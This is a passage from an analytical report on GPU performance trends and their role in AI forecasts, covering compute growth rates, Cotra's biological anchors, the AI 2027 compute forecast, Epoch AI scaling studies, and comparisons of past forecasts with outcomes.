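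These shares come from arithmetic and do not show what would have happened if chips had stopped improving. Some companies probably spent more because the new chips offered better value, so better hardware probably caused part of the growth in spending. Others might have bought more of the old chips to make up for the lack of improvement.

The first formula, which uses the number of chips, gives another way to divide growth in total computing power between more chips and more powerful ones. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments rose by about 65 per cent in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled. Computing power per chip therefore rose by about 21 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, 72 per cent of the growth came from more chips and 28 per cent from more powerful ones.

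### The largest clusters

Worldwide sales include chips that thousands of companies use for unrelated purposes. For the biggest training runs, the size of the largest single systems matters more. In a data set of over 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter's summary of the research. This leaves

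2.5 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1.56

or 56 per cent a year for performance per chip. More chips and better chips thus contributed almost equally on a logarithmic scale. The rate per chip is close to the 51 per cent a year by which the dense FP16 peak rose from the V100 to the B200.

The hardware cost of these systems doubled every 13 months, or grew 1.9-fold a year. Cost per chip therefore rose by about 19 per cent a year, similar to the 21 per cent between the P100 and the GB300. Performance per dollar grew by about a third each year, more slowly than the 49 per cent for recent chip sales. The supercomputer data cover several years before Blackwell, and clusters also need equipment that has improved more slowly than the chips.

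Growth in the largest installations has since become faster. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing power in a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The record rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in August 2024 to 300,000 at the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle in June 2025. These records are for sites, while the earlier 2.5-fold rate is for individual supercomputers, so the two rates are only roughly comparable. The record can also grow faster than the industry's total computing power for a while if companies concentrate more of their chips in one place.

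OpenAI's total capacity shows how much of this growth comes from building more. The company disclosed about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a 9.5-fold increase. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power rose 16.5-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million. Computing power per watt therefore rose only about 1.7-fold in two years. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of the growth came from using more electricity, though this split is approximate because the 2023 capacity figure is rounded.

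## How forecasts of AI progress use hardware trends

Forecasts built on hardware trends have two steps. The first estimates how many operations developers will be able to use to train a model in some future year, and the second estimates what such a model could do. GPU figures enter in the first step:

training compute = number of chips × peak throughput × utilisation × training time

number of chips = spending ÷ price per chip

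Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, supplies a worked case. He thinks OpenAI's largest training run of 2024 was equivalent to running 100,000 H100s for four months, or 10.5 million seconds. With a utilisation of 30 per cent, that is

100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.30 × 10.5 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Elsewhere Dean assumes 40 per cent, which would raise the result by a third.

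Researchers also use the equation to estimate the training compute of past models. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) counted operations directly where developers had described their models in enough detail. Otherwise it estimated them from the hardware and training time, often assuming a utilisation of 10 per cent and sometimes guessing the GPU from the year of publication. The historical record of training compute therefore depends partly on peak throughput figures. If true utilisation was 30 per cent throughout, the estimates that assumed 10 per cent are three times too low, but their growth rate is unaffected.

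The right hardware trend depends on which resource the forecaster treats as scarce. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) both start from money, so they need throughput per dollar. Dean starts from the output of chip factories and needs throughput per unit of silicon area. A 2024 Epoch AI study of whether scaling can continue to 2030 considers several limits, including electricity, for which the relevant figure is throughput per watt.

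| Scarce resource | Hardware trend needed | Growth per year | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Peak per chip | 36% (general cores only) to 62% (pooled FP16) | – |
| Money | Peak per dollar | 32% (Cotra), 40–49% (recent sales) | Cotra; Whitfill and colleagues |
| Silicon | Peak per unit of area | 35% | Dean |
| Electricity | Peak per watt | 27% (V100 to B200, FP16) | Epoch AI |

### Growth in training compute and the chips' share of it

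Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold. Earlier estimates varied more, mostly because researchers chose different models:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018, about 15 models | 3.4 months | 11.5× | 2.8 years |
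| *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, models since about 2010 | 6 months | 4× | 5 years |
| The same study, largest corporate models since about 2015 | 10 months | 2.3× | 8.3 years |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× | 4.3 years |

Better chips account for a minority of this growth. If peak throughput per chip grows 36 per cent a year, its share of fivefold growth on a logarithmic scale is

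ln 1.36 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.19

If chip performance grows by 62 per cent a year, it accounts for 30 per cent of the growth in training compute. More chips, longer training runs and better utilisation must account for the rest, a factor of 3.1 to 3.7 a year. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, puts annual growth since 2010 at 4.2-fold for compute and 1.35-fold for hardware performance, which makes the chips' share 21 per cent.

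Company plans suggest a similar split. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* cites forecasts that OpenAI's and Anthropic's power capacity will grow 2.5- to 3-fold in 2026, which Epoch AI expects to roughly quadruple their computing power. Better chips would then contribute a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, or between a fifth and a third of the growth.

Spending has risen just as steeply. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. Only part of this money pays for training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. The largest training run can therefore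 grow more slowly than a company's total compute spending.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's report estimates when someone will be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution's. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, she separates how much compute the training would require from how much a developer could buy in a given year.

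To estimate how much computation general intelligence requires, Cotra treats the human brain as proof that some amount is enough. Nobody knows which amount is the right comparison, so she uses six hypotheses, called anchors. They include the computation in a single human lifetime, the computation in the whole of evolution, and three estimates based on neural networks trained on tasks of different lengths. In an interview on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that the combined estimate spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

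Cotra's model uses the hardware trend to project how much compute developers can afford. It measures the trend in FLOP per dollar, the total number of operations a dollar buys at a utilisation of about a third. The model assumes 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, doubling every 2.5 years up to a ceiling of 10²⁴. The ceiling is 2.5 million times the 2025 level, or 6.4 orders of magnitude higher, and at a steady pace hardware would reach it in about 2078. The model also assumes that the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the output of the largest economy. After that, it grows with the economy at 3 per cent a year.

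Multiplying the two gives the affordable compute. The table assumes that the largest economy produced $21 trillion in 2020 and leaves out improvements in algorithms.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest training budget | Affordable training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ |
| 2050 | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | $510 billion | 2 × 10³² |
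| 2075 | 4.2 × 10²³ | $1.1 trillion | 4 × 10³⁵ |

Until 2040, spending grows faster than FLOP per dollar. From about 2042, when the spending limit takes effect, nearly all growth in affordable compute comes from cheaper hardware. The price assumption therefore matters much more for dates after 2042 than for earlier ones. If FLOP per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, as recent chip sales suggest, a developer could afford the 2050 amount in about 2042. If it doubled every 3.0 years, the rate for top GPUs in Epoch AI's 2022 study, the date would be about 2054. Cotra also assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute required over time, which narrows these differences.

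The ceiling matters for the most demanding anchors but has little effect on her central estimate of 2052, when hardware would still be about three orders of magnitude below the ceiling. Once hardware stops improving and spending grows only 3 per cent a year, the compute a developer can afford takes 78 years to grow tenfold. A developer who could not afford the compute required by the evolution anchor by 2078 would therefore probably have to wait for better algorithms.

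*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* calls it too optimistic to expect compute prices to keep halving every 2.5 years for half a century. It also raises a more serious objection, doubting that the report's arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. The report's range for the compute required spans 22 orders of magnitude, and all the hardware progress it assumes covers less than a third of that range.

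The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a rough test of which inputs people disagree about. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* took forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithms from the tournament's superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and put them into Cotra's model. This gave a probability of about 35 per cent for TAI by 2070, compared with more than 50 per cent using Cotra's own inputs. But when the tournament asked the superforecasters for this probability directly, their median answer was 3.75 per cent. Most of their scepticism must have concerned the training requirement, or whether enough compute would produce TAI at all.

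### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027. The authors called 2027 their most likely single year, and their median dates were later. Dean's supplement, from April 2025, provides the compute figures. It multiplies three growth rates:

1.35 (chip efficiency) × 1.65 (chip production) × 1.5 (leading company's share) ≈ 3.3

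Dean rounds the combined effect of the first two factors to 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's stock of AI computing power, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Including the third factor gives 3.4-fold annual growth for the leading company. Chip efficiency accounts for a quarter of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

The figure of 1.35 comes from Epoch AI's historical trend, and Dean checks it against NVIDIA's plans. He expected Rubin to have six times the H100's FP16 peak on 2.4 times the silicon, a 2.5-fold gain in throughput per unit of area over three years. (NVIDIA now lists Rubin at four times the H100's FP16 peak.) He divides by area because his production figure already counts the total area of chips made. A forecaster who combined growth in silicon area with the 62 per cent growth in peak per chip would count the larger packages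 twice.

Dean bases his forecast of chip production on the scarcest input in the supply chain. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3 per cent of the output of the relevant TSMC production lines, so he does not expect a shortage of wafers before 2028. Advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the memory itself are scarcer. He expects capacity for both to double each year, but divides this growth by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. After 2027, he expects the supply of wafers to limit production, slowing its annual growth from a factor of 1.65 to about 1.25. If efficiency kept improving at the same rate, it would then account for 57 per cent of the growth in chip output, up from 37 per cent.

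The last factor is the leading company's share of the world's AI compute, which Dean projects will rise from about 5 per cent at the end of 2024 to 20 per cent at the end of 2027. This rise adds more to the growth of the company's compute than better chips do, but it cannot continue for long, since two more years of 1.5-fold annual growth would bring the share to 45 per cent.

One of the scenario's training runs, Agent-1, shows how the figures combine. It lasts eight months, from July 2025 to February 2026, when the world has an average of 18 million H100-equivalents. The leading company has 9 per cent of them and uses 40 per cent of its share for training:

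18 million × 0.09 × 0.40 = 648,000 H100-equivalents

648,000 × 989 trillion × 0.30 × 21 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The next model, Agent-2, reaches 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute by March 2027. This figure is the source of the prediction on AI 2027's *Research* page that developers would train models with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in mid-2022, so the prediction implies that training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year.

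Dean expects the company to use 6 per cent of its compute for AI systems that do research, and he estimates how many it could run from total memory bandwidth instead of peak throughput. His hypothetical inference chip for 2027 has the peak throughput of 100 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 200. A forecast based on FLOP/s alone would have predicted half the decoding speed for these chips.

The project behind the scenario estimated in 2025 that AI computing would reach 435 gigawatts by 2030, but its forthcoming work projects slower growth, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Europe 2031 projects about 370 gigawatts by 2031, up from 30 at the start of 2026, with yearly growth falling from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold. It expects the supply of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, to be the main limit. About 700 of these machines could in theory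 produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 to 2031, or half that if half their time went to other products.

A forecast in gigawatts leaves out improvements in efficiency. If electrical power grows twelvefold over five years, it grows about 1.64-fold a year. If throughput per watt also rose 27 per cent a year, computing power would grow about 2.1-fold a year, or about 40-fold over the five years.

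The second step has changed the project's forecast dates more than the first. The project's later model uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. To estimate how much effective compute would automate coding, the team originally extended a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to make this estimate. One uses revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

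Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts for an AI system that outperforms the best human researchers to 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given such a system a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They did so because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. Their argument does not require chips to improve faster than Dean assumed.

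### Epoch AI on scaling to 2030

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI examined what could stop the growth in training compute. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, using about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run. At fivefold growth a year, it would take 3.7 years to get from there to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

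The study examined four possible limits: electricity, chip production, training data and latency. Rubin's specifications show how chip figures affect the first two. Suppose that a developer wants to complete the run in six months. The result depends heavily on the format:

| | FP16 at 40% utilisation | FP8 at 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Useful teraFLOPS per GPU | 1,600 | 5,250 |
| GPUs needed | 7.9 million | 2.4 million |
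| Power at 2,500 watts per GPU | 20 gigawatts | 6 gigawatts |

Even the lower figure is more than five times the capacity of the largest known AI data centre, the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.1 gigawatts. The developer would have to build much larger sites or split the run among several sites with fast connections between them. Extending the run to twelve months would also halve both the power and the number of chips needed.

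Chip production may be less of a constraint. In 8-bit throughput, 2.4 million Rubin GPUs equal 21 million H100s, about a fifth of the stock that Dean projects for the end of 2027. However, other developers will want the same chips, and companies also need them to serve users.

Faster chips do not increase the supply of training data. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would suit a model with 41 trillion parameters and 820 trillion tokens. That is 82 times the 10 trillion tokens in NVIDIA's FP4 training test. Developers might fill the gap with images, video or model-written text, but how useful such data would be for training is a separate question from hardware.

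Latency is the minimum delay before one operation can pass its result to the next. Training updates the weights in sequence, and each update requires a forward and a backward pass through every layer. A run with 8.2 million updates of 100 million tokens each has 1.9 seconds per update if it must finish in six months. In a model with 250 layers, that leaves about 4 milliseconds for each layer per pass. Training on the same data in batches of 10 million tokens takes ten times as many updates, which reduces the time to 0.4 milliseconds. Adding chips reduces the time spent on arithmetic, but data then has to travel farther. Larger batches would allow more time per update, but beyond the critical batch size they waste compute.

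The study projected that power and chip supply would become limiting before data or latency. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* covers the second step, predicting what the resulting models could do, especially in scientific research. It also considers how much economic value AI would have to produce to justify the investment. In practice, money is a fifth limit, and it may be the first one a single company reaches.

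### How a compute slowdown would delay capabilities

Whitfill and colleagues modelled what would happen if money became the limit. They measured capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes with 50 per cent reliability. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also require compute, and gets harder as the easier ideas run out. After a short adjustment period, the growth rates follow a simple relation:

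growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

The growth rates here are logarithmic. The team estimates e, the effect of training compute with fixed algorithms, at 0.454, so doubling that compute makes the time horizon 1.37 times as long. For r, the effect of experimental compute on algorithms, they cite an estimate of about 0.95. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute. If compute growth then slowed from fivefold to 2.24-fold a year, halving the logarithmic rate, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every 7.

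Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, as reported in the press, and then held growth at the 2029–2030 rate. They converted dollars to FLOP by assuming that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and they acknowledge that the conversion involved guesswork about GPUs, prices and utilisation. OpenAI's projected compute stays close to its earlier trend until about 2028, then grows more slowly. In their forecast, AI agents complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years, because harder milestones come later and more of the time before they are reached falls in the period of slow growth.

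An error in the hardware trend partly cancels in this method, because the same trend affects both past and future compute. For example, if spending growth falls from 3.5-fold a year in the past to 1.3-fold in future, and FLOP per dollar improves 49 per cent a year throughout, the time horizon's doubling time rises from 7 months to 17.5. If FLOP per dollar improves 32 per cent a year instead, the doubling time rises to 20 months. The fall in spending growth affects the result here far more than the choice of hardware rate does.

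Whitfill and colleagues tested the model by comparing versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 that differed in size but used the same algorithms. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91 per cent of the variation within each group, and 95 per cent after an adjustment for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data. This supports a steady relation between compute and the time horizon, but the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. When the team accounted for this, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

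The weakest assumption is that algorithmic progress is limited by compute and not by labour. Including human researchers in the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth then slows growth in the time horizon by 45 per cent instead of 50. AI researchers could matter much more, and the model explicitly excludes self-reinforcing progress through software alone. METR's 2026 estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic suggests that AI labour already has a large effect. AI researchers also need compute to run, so slower compute growth would still delay progress, but the delays of four and seven years are better read as estimates that assume AI does not speed up its own development.

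### A thousandfold increase, with different rates

The effect of the GPU trend on a forecast depends on what else is growing. A 1,000-fold increase, like the one AI 2027 expects over GPT-4, takes almost exactly ten doublings. If developers kept the same number of chips and ran them for the same time, so that only chip speed grew, it would take:

- 23 years at a doubling time of 2.3 years, Epoch AI's rate without the move to tensor cores
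- 14 years at 1.43 years, the pooled FP16 rate of Del Sozzo and colleagues
- 8 years at 0.8 years, the rate in Huang's comparison of sparse FP4 with dense FP16

The choice of trend thus changes the waiting time by 15 years. But if total training compute grows fivefold a year, the increase takes

ln 1,000 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 4.3 years

If chips contribute 62 per cent a year to that growth, everything else contributes a factor of 3.08. If chips improve by only 36 per cent a year, total growth falls to 4.2-fold a year and the increase takes 4.8 years. The choice between the two chip rates therefore changes the forecast by half a year, compared with more than eight years when only chips improve.

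The first column below gives the combined growth in the number of chips, training time and utilisation.

| Growth from everything else, per year | Years to 1,000-fold, chips at 62% | Years to 1,000-fold, chips at 36% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.08× | 4.3 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| 2× | 5.9 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 1.5× | 7.8 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 1.2× | 10.4 | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| None | 14.3 | 22.5 | 8.2 |

If spending growth slows, the increase takes longer, and the choice of hardware trend matters more. For forecasts of the next few years, an analyst should probably put more effort into estimating investment than into choosing between hardware growth rates of 36 and 62 per cent. For the 2030s, the hardware growth rate may determine the forecast, but it may also be lower by then because of limits on transistors and number formats.

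The last row assumes a fixed number of chips, which still requires a growing budget because chip prices rise. With a fixed budget, 1,000-fold growth would take 17 years if throughput per dollar rose 49 per cent a year, or 21 years if it rose 40 per cent. With a fixed supply of electricity, it would take 29 years if throughput per watt kept improving at its past rate.

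## How hardware-based forecasts have compared with what happened

Forecasters have so far predicted computing power more accurately than AI capabilities. Cotra and Dean both came within a factor of two of the computing power available in 2025. Capabilities have grown faster than training compute alone would suggest, at least on benchmarks.

### Cotra's prices and budgets

In 2020 Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP of training in 2025. For a comparison with real chips, take an H100 at $26,000, the middle of Epoch AI's price range for that year, and run it for three years (95 million seconds) at a third of its dense FP16 peak:

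989 trillion × ⅓ × 95 million ÷ 26,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar

If servers, buildings and electricity double the cost, a dollar buys 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, 1.5 times what Cotra assumed. Using the FP8 peak at the same utilisation would raise that to three times her assumption. The choice of number format therefore matters more here than the error in her estimate of chips.

Cotra also assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost roughly $0.8 billion at 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The compute estimate depends on how much reinforcement learning xAI used after pretraining the model to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI assumed that this stage used between 10 and 100 per cent as much compute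 as pretraining, which gives a range of about 4 × 10²⁶ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Her growth rates look too low by recent standards. She projected that FLOP per dollar would rise 32 per cent a year and the largest budget 41 per cent, which together would increase training compute 1.9-fold a year. The training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Throughput per dollar has risen faster than she projected, by 40 to 49 per cent a year, but on a logarithmic scale this explains only 6 to 12 per cent of the gap between 1.9 and 5. Most of the rest comes from faster growth in spending. Buyers roughly doubled their spending on AI chips each year between 2023 and 2025.

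Cotra's forecast of slower growth could still prove more accurate in the long run. Epoch AI argues that continued scaling would require a faster overall buildout, which would take dramatic economic changes when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

### The chip stock in AI 2027

Dean's projections for AI 2027 are only twenty months old, but several of them can already be compared with estimates of what companies bought.

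| Quantity | Dean's projection | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, March 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 10 million | 6.6 million |
| World stock, start of 2026 | 19 million | just over 15 million |
| Yearly growth of the stock | 2.25× | 2.6× |
| Leading company's stock, around the end of 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Rubin's peak relative to the H100 | 6× | 4.0× in FP16, 8.8× in FP8 |

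The 6.6 million is calculated backwards from Epoch AI's count of 15 million, using its finding that the stock tripled during 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, gives the growth rate of 2.6 for a year ending in late 2026. Dean overestimated the starting stock and underestimated its growth, and the two errors are cancelling out. Two more years of 2.6-fold growth would bring the stock to about 100 million at the end of 2027, matching his figure.

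In forecasting the leading company's compute, Dean overestimated the world's stock of compute and underestimated OpenAI's share of it. The choice of number format made no difference up to 2025, but it will matter from now on. Rubin's throughput is a third below Dean's expectation in FP16 and almost 50% above it in FP8, so his forecast for 2027 could look too high or too low depending on the format used.

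Dean's projections for training runs are harder to check. In the scenario, Agent-1 finishes training in February 2026 with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4, and no developer has disclosed a run of that size. If none took place, it was probably because companies gave a smaller share of their chips to any single run than Dean projected, since OpenAI had about as many chips as projected.

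Spending is quite predictable over a few months. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion of capital spending by large technology companies for the first quarter of 2026, and that the companies spent $156.1 billion.

### The 3.4-month doubling

The largest error came from extending a trend in training compute itself. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. GPT-3, released in 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4 came out 61 months later, and the 2018 rate would have given it

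3.1 × 10²³ × 2^(61 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

or about 160 times the actual estimate. Growth between the two models was 4.2-fold a year, a doubling every six months or so. That matches *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, which used a much larger sample and concluded that forecasts based on the 2018 figure had been biased towards rapid growth by about a factor of two.

Faster chips accounted for only a modest part of the earlier boom in training compute. The peak throughput of NVIDIA's best data-centre GPU rose about 32-fold from the K20X of 2012 to the V100 of 2017, including the gains from tensor cores and 16-bit numbers. The remaining growth, a factor of more than 9,000, came from additional chips, longer runs and better utilisation. Extending the trend therefore assumed that developers would keep increasing these other inputs about sixfold every year. The forecast was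 wrong mainly in its assumption about spending, and relying on a sample of about 15 models made the error worse.

Estimates of past training compute are also less exact than such calculations suggest. To estimate the compute for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Epoch AI multiplied 2.1 million H100-hours by 30 per cent of the FP8 peak, which gave 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before an allowance for later training. Using 30 per cent of the FP16 peak would have halved the result. The 30 per cent assumption can be checked against DeepSeek-V3, because its developers published both its chip-hours and the amount of text they used. Its utilisation works out at 22 per cent of the FP8 peak, so assuming 30 per cent would have overstated its training compute by a third.

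### Capability since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between late 2021 and late 2025, letting the date where the lines meet vary. In the best fit, the lines meet in April 2024, and growth is 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 after. The 90 per cent interval for the speed-up is 1.3- to 3.1-fold, and the interval for the date begins in March 2023.

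Two straight lines can also fit data that follow a smooth curve, and this analysis did not test that alternative. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well they predicted data held back from the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Its newer estimate is a gain of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, and 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

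Growth in compute did not speed up in the same way. Training compute kept growing about fivefold a year, and according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter slowed after a surge in 2023. If index points rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, a 1.85-fold acceleration would have required compute to grow almost 20-fold a year.

Individual models show how loose the connection has become:

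| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (tuned GPT-3) | January 2022 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 104.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

From InstructGPT to GPT-4, training compute rose 68-fold and the index rose 21 points, or about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the threefold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 should have added 6 points, but the index rose 24. Even if GPT-5 used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range, the expected gain would be 11 points. Scores for the oldest models are very uncertain, but that uncertainty can't easily explain why gpt-oss scores 14 points higher than GPT-4 with less than a quarter of the compute.

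The timing also suggests that hardware wasn't the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's page of short posts that was still growing in late 2026, separates the index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. Both companies got better chips, so a gap of a year or more looks more like the two adopting a technique at different times.

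Benchmarks may also exaggerate how far capability has come. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI 2027 with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that AI systems complete with 80 per cent success. The tasks in the scenario are more than 110 times as long as those at either company. Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met its standard for an employee. So AI 2027 has a good record on computing power but a much poorer one on practical work. On well-specified tasks, however, progress has been fast enough that the AI 2027 team moved its own forecasts earlier.

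### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Another measure, pretraining loss, is closer to what training compute directly affects. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.6 gives 0.51.

Pachocki (2026) published this figure for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measured on code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability given to the right token rose by 2 per cent a year before the change and by 17 per cent a year after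 it.

Standard scaling laws would suggest the opposite. Under these laws, multiplying compute by a given factor cuts the reducible loss, the part that training can still remove, by a fixed proportion. Suppose the reducible loss is 0.40 and steady growth in compute cuts it by 10 per cent a year. The loss then falls by less each year, by 0.040 in the first, 0.036 in the second and about 0.032 in the third.

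Extra compute might still explain the break. Ignoring the slowdown, a fall 7.1 times as fast requires the logarithm of compute to grow 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's training compute grew only about 1.6-fold a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it would now need to grow about 30-fold a year, which a company with a large reserve of chips might manage for a short time. If OpenAI had been increasing its pretraining compute fivefold a year, it would need a 90,000-fold yearly increase, which is impossible.

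gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes roughly this explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its technical problems, applied two years of accumulated research and put its unused computing power to work. If that is right, the slow years understated what the hardware allowed, and the fast months are a period of catching up. METR's data cannot settle the matter. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, and without it an outsider cannot separate more compute from better methods.

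The measurement also has weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI's test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss per token. Recent models are also trained on more code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that the additional code made little difference among open models, because losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated.

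Whatever caused the break, loss leaves out a lot of what makes models useful. Mowshowitz points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period in which the ECI of OpenAI's best model rose by 26 points. Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and stressed that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning.

Ivanov fitted the ECI scores of 19 open reasoning models to their pretraining loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 per cent of the rate for the best open models (95 per cent interval, 35 to 75). About half of the progress in open models therefore came from outside pretraining, though the proportion at the leading companies may differ.

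The capability indices have not shown a jump to match the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing more tokens before they answer.

### Algorithms, data and longer answers

A common objection to hardware-based forecasts is that developers keep finding ways to get more from each FLOP, and these results support it. Estimates of these gains vary widely.

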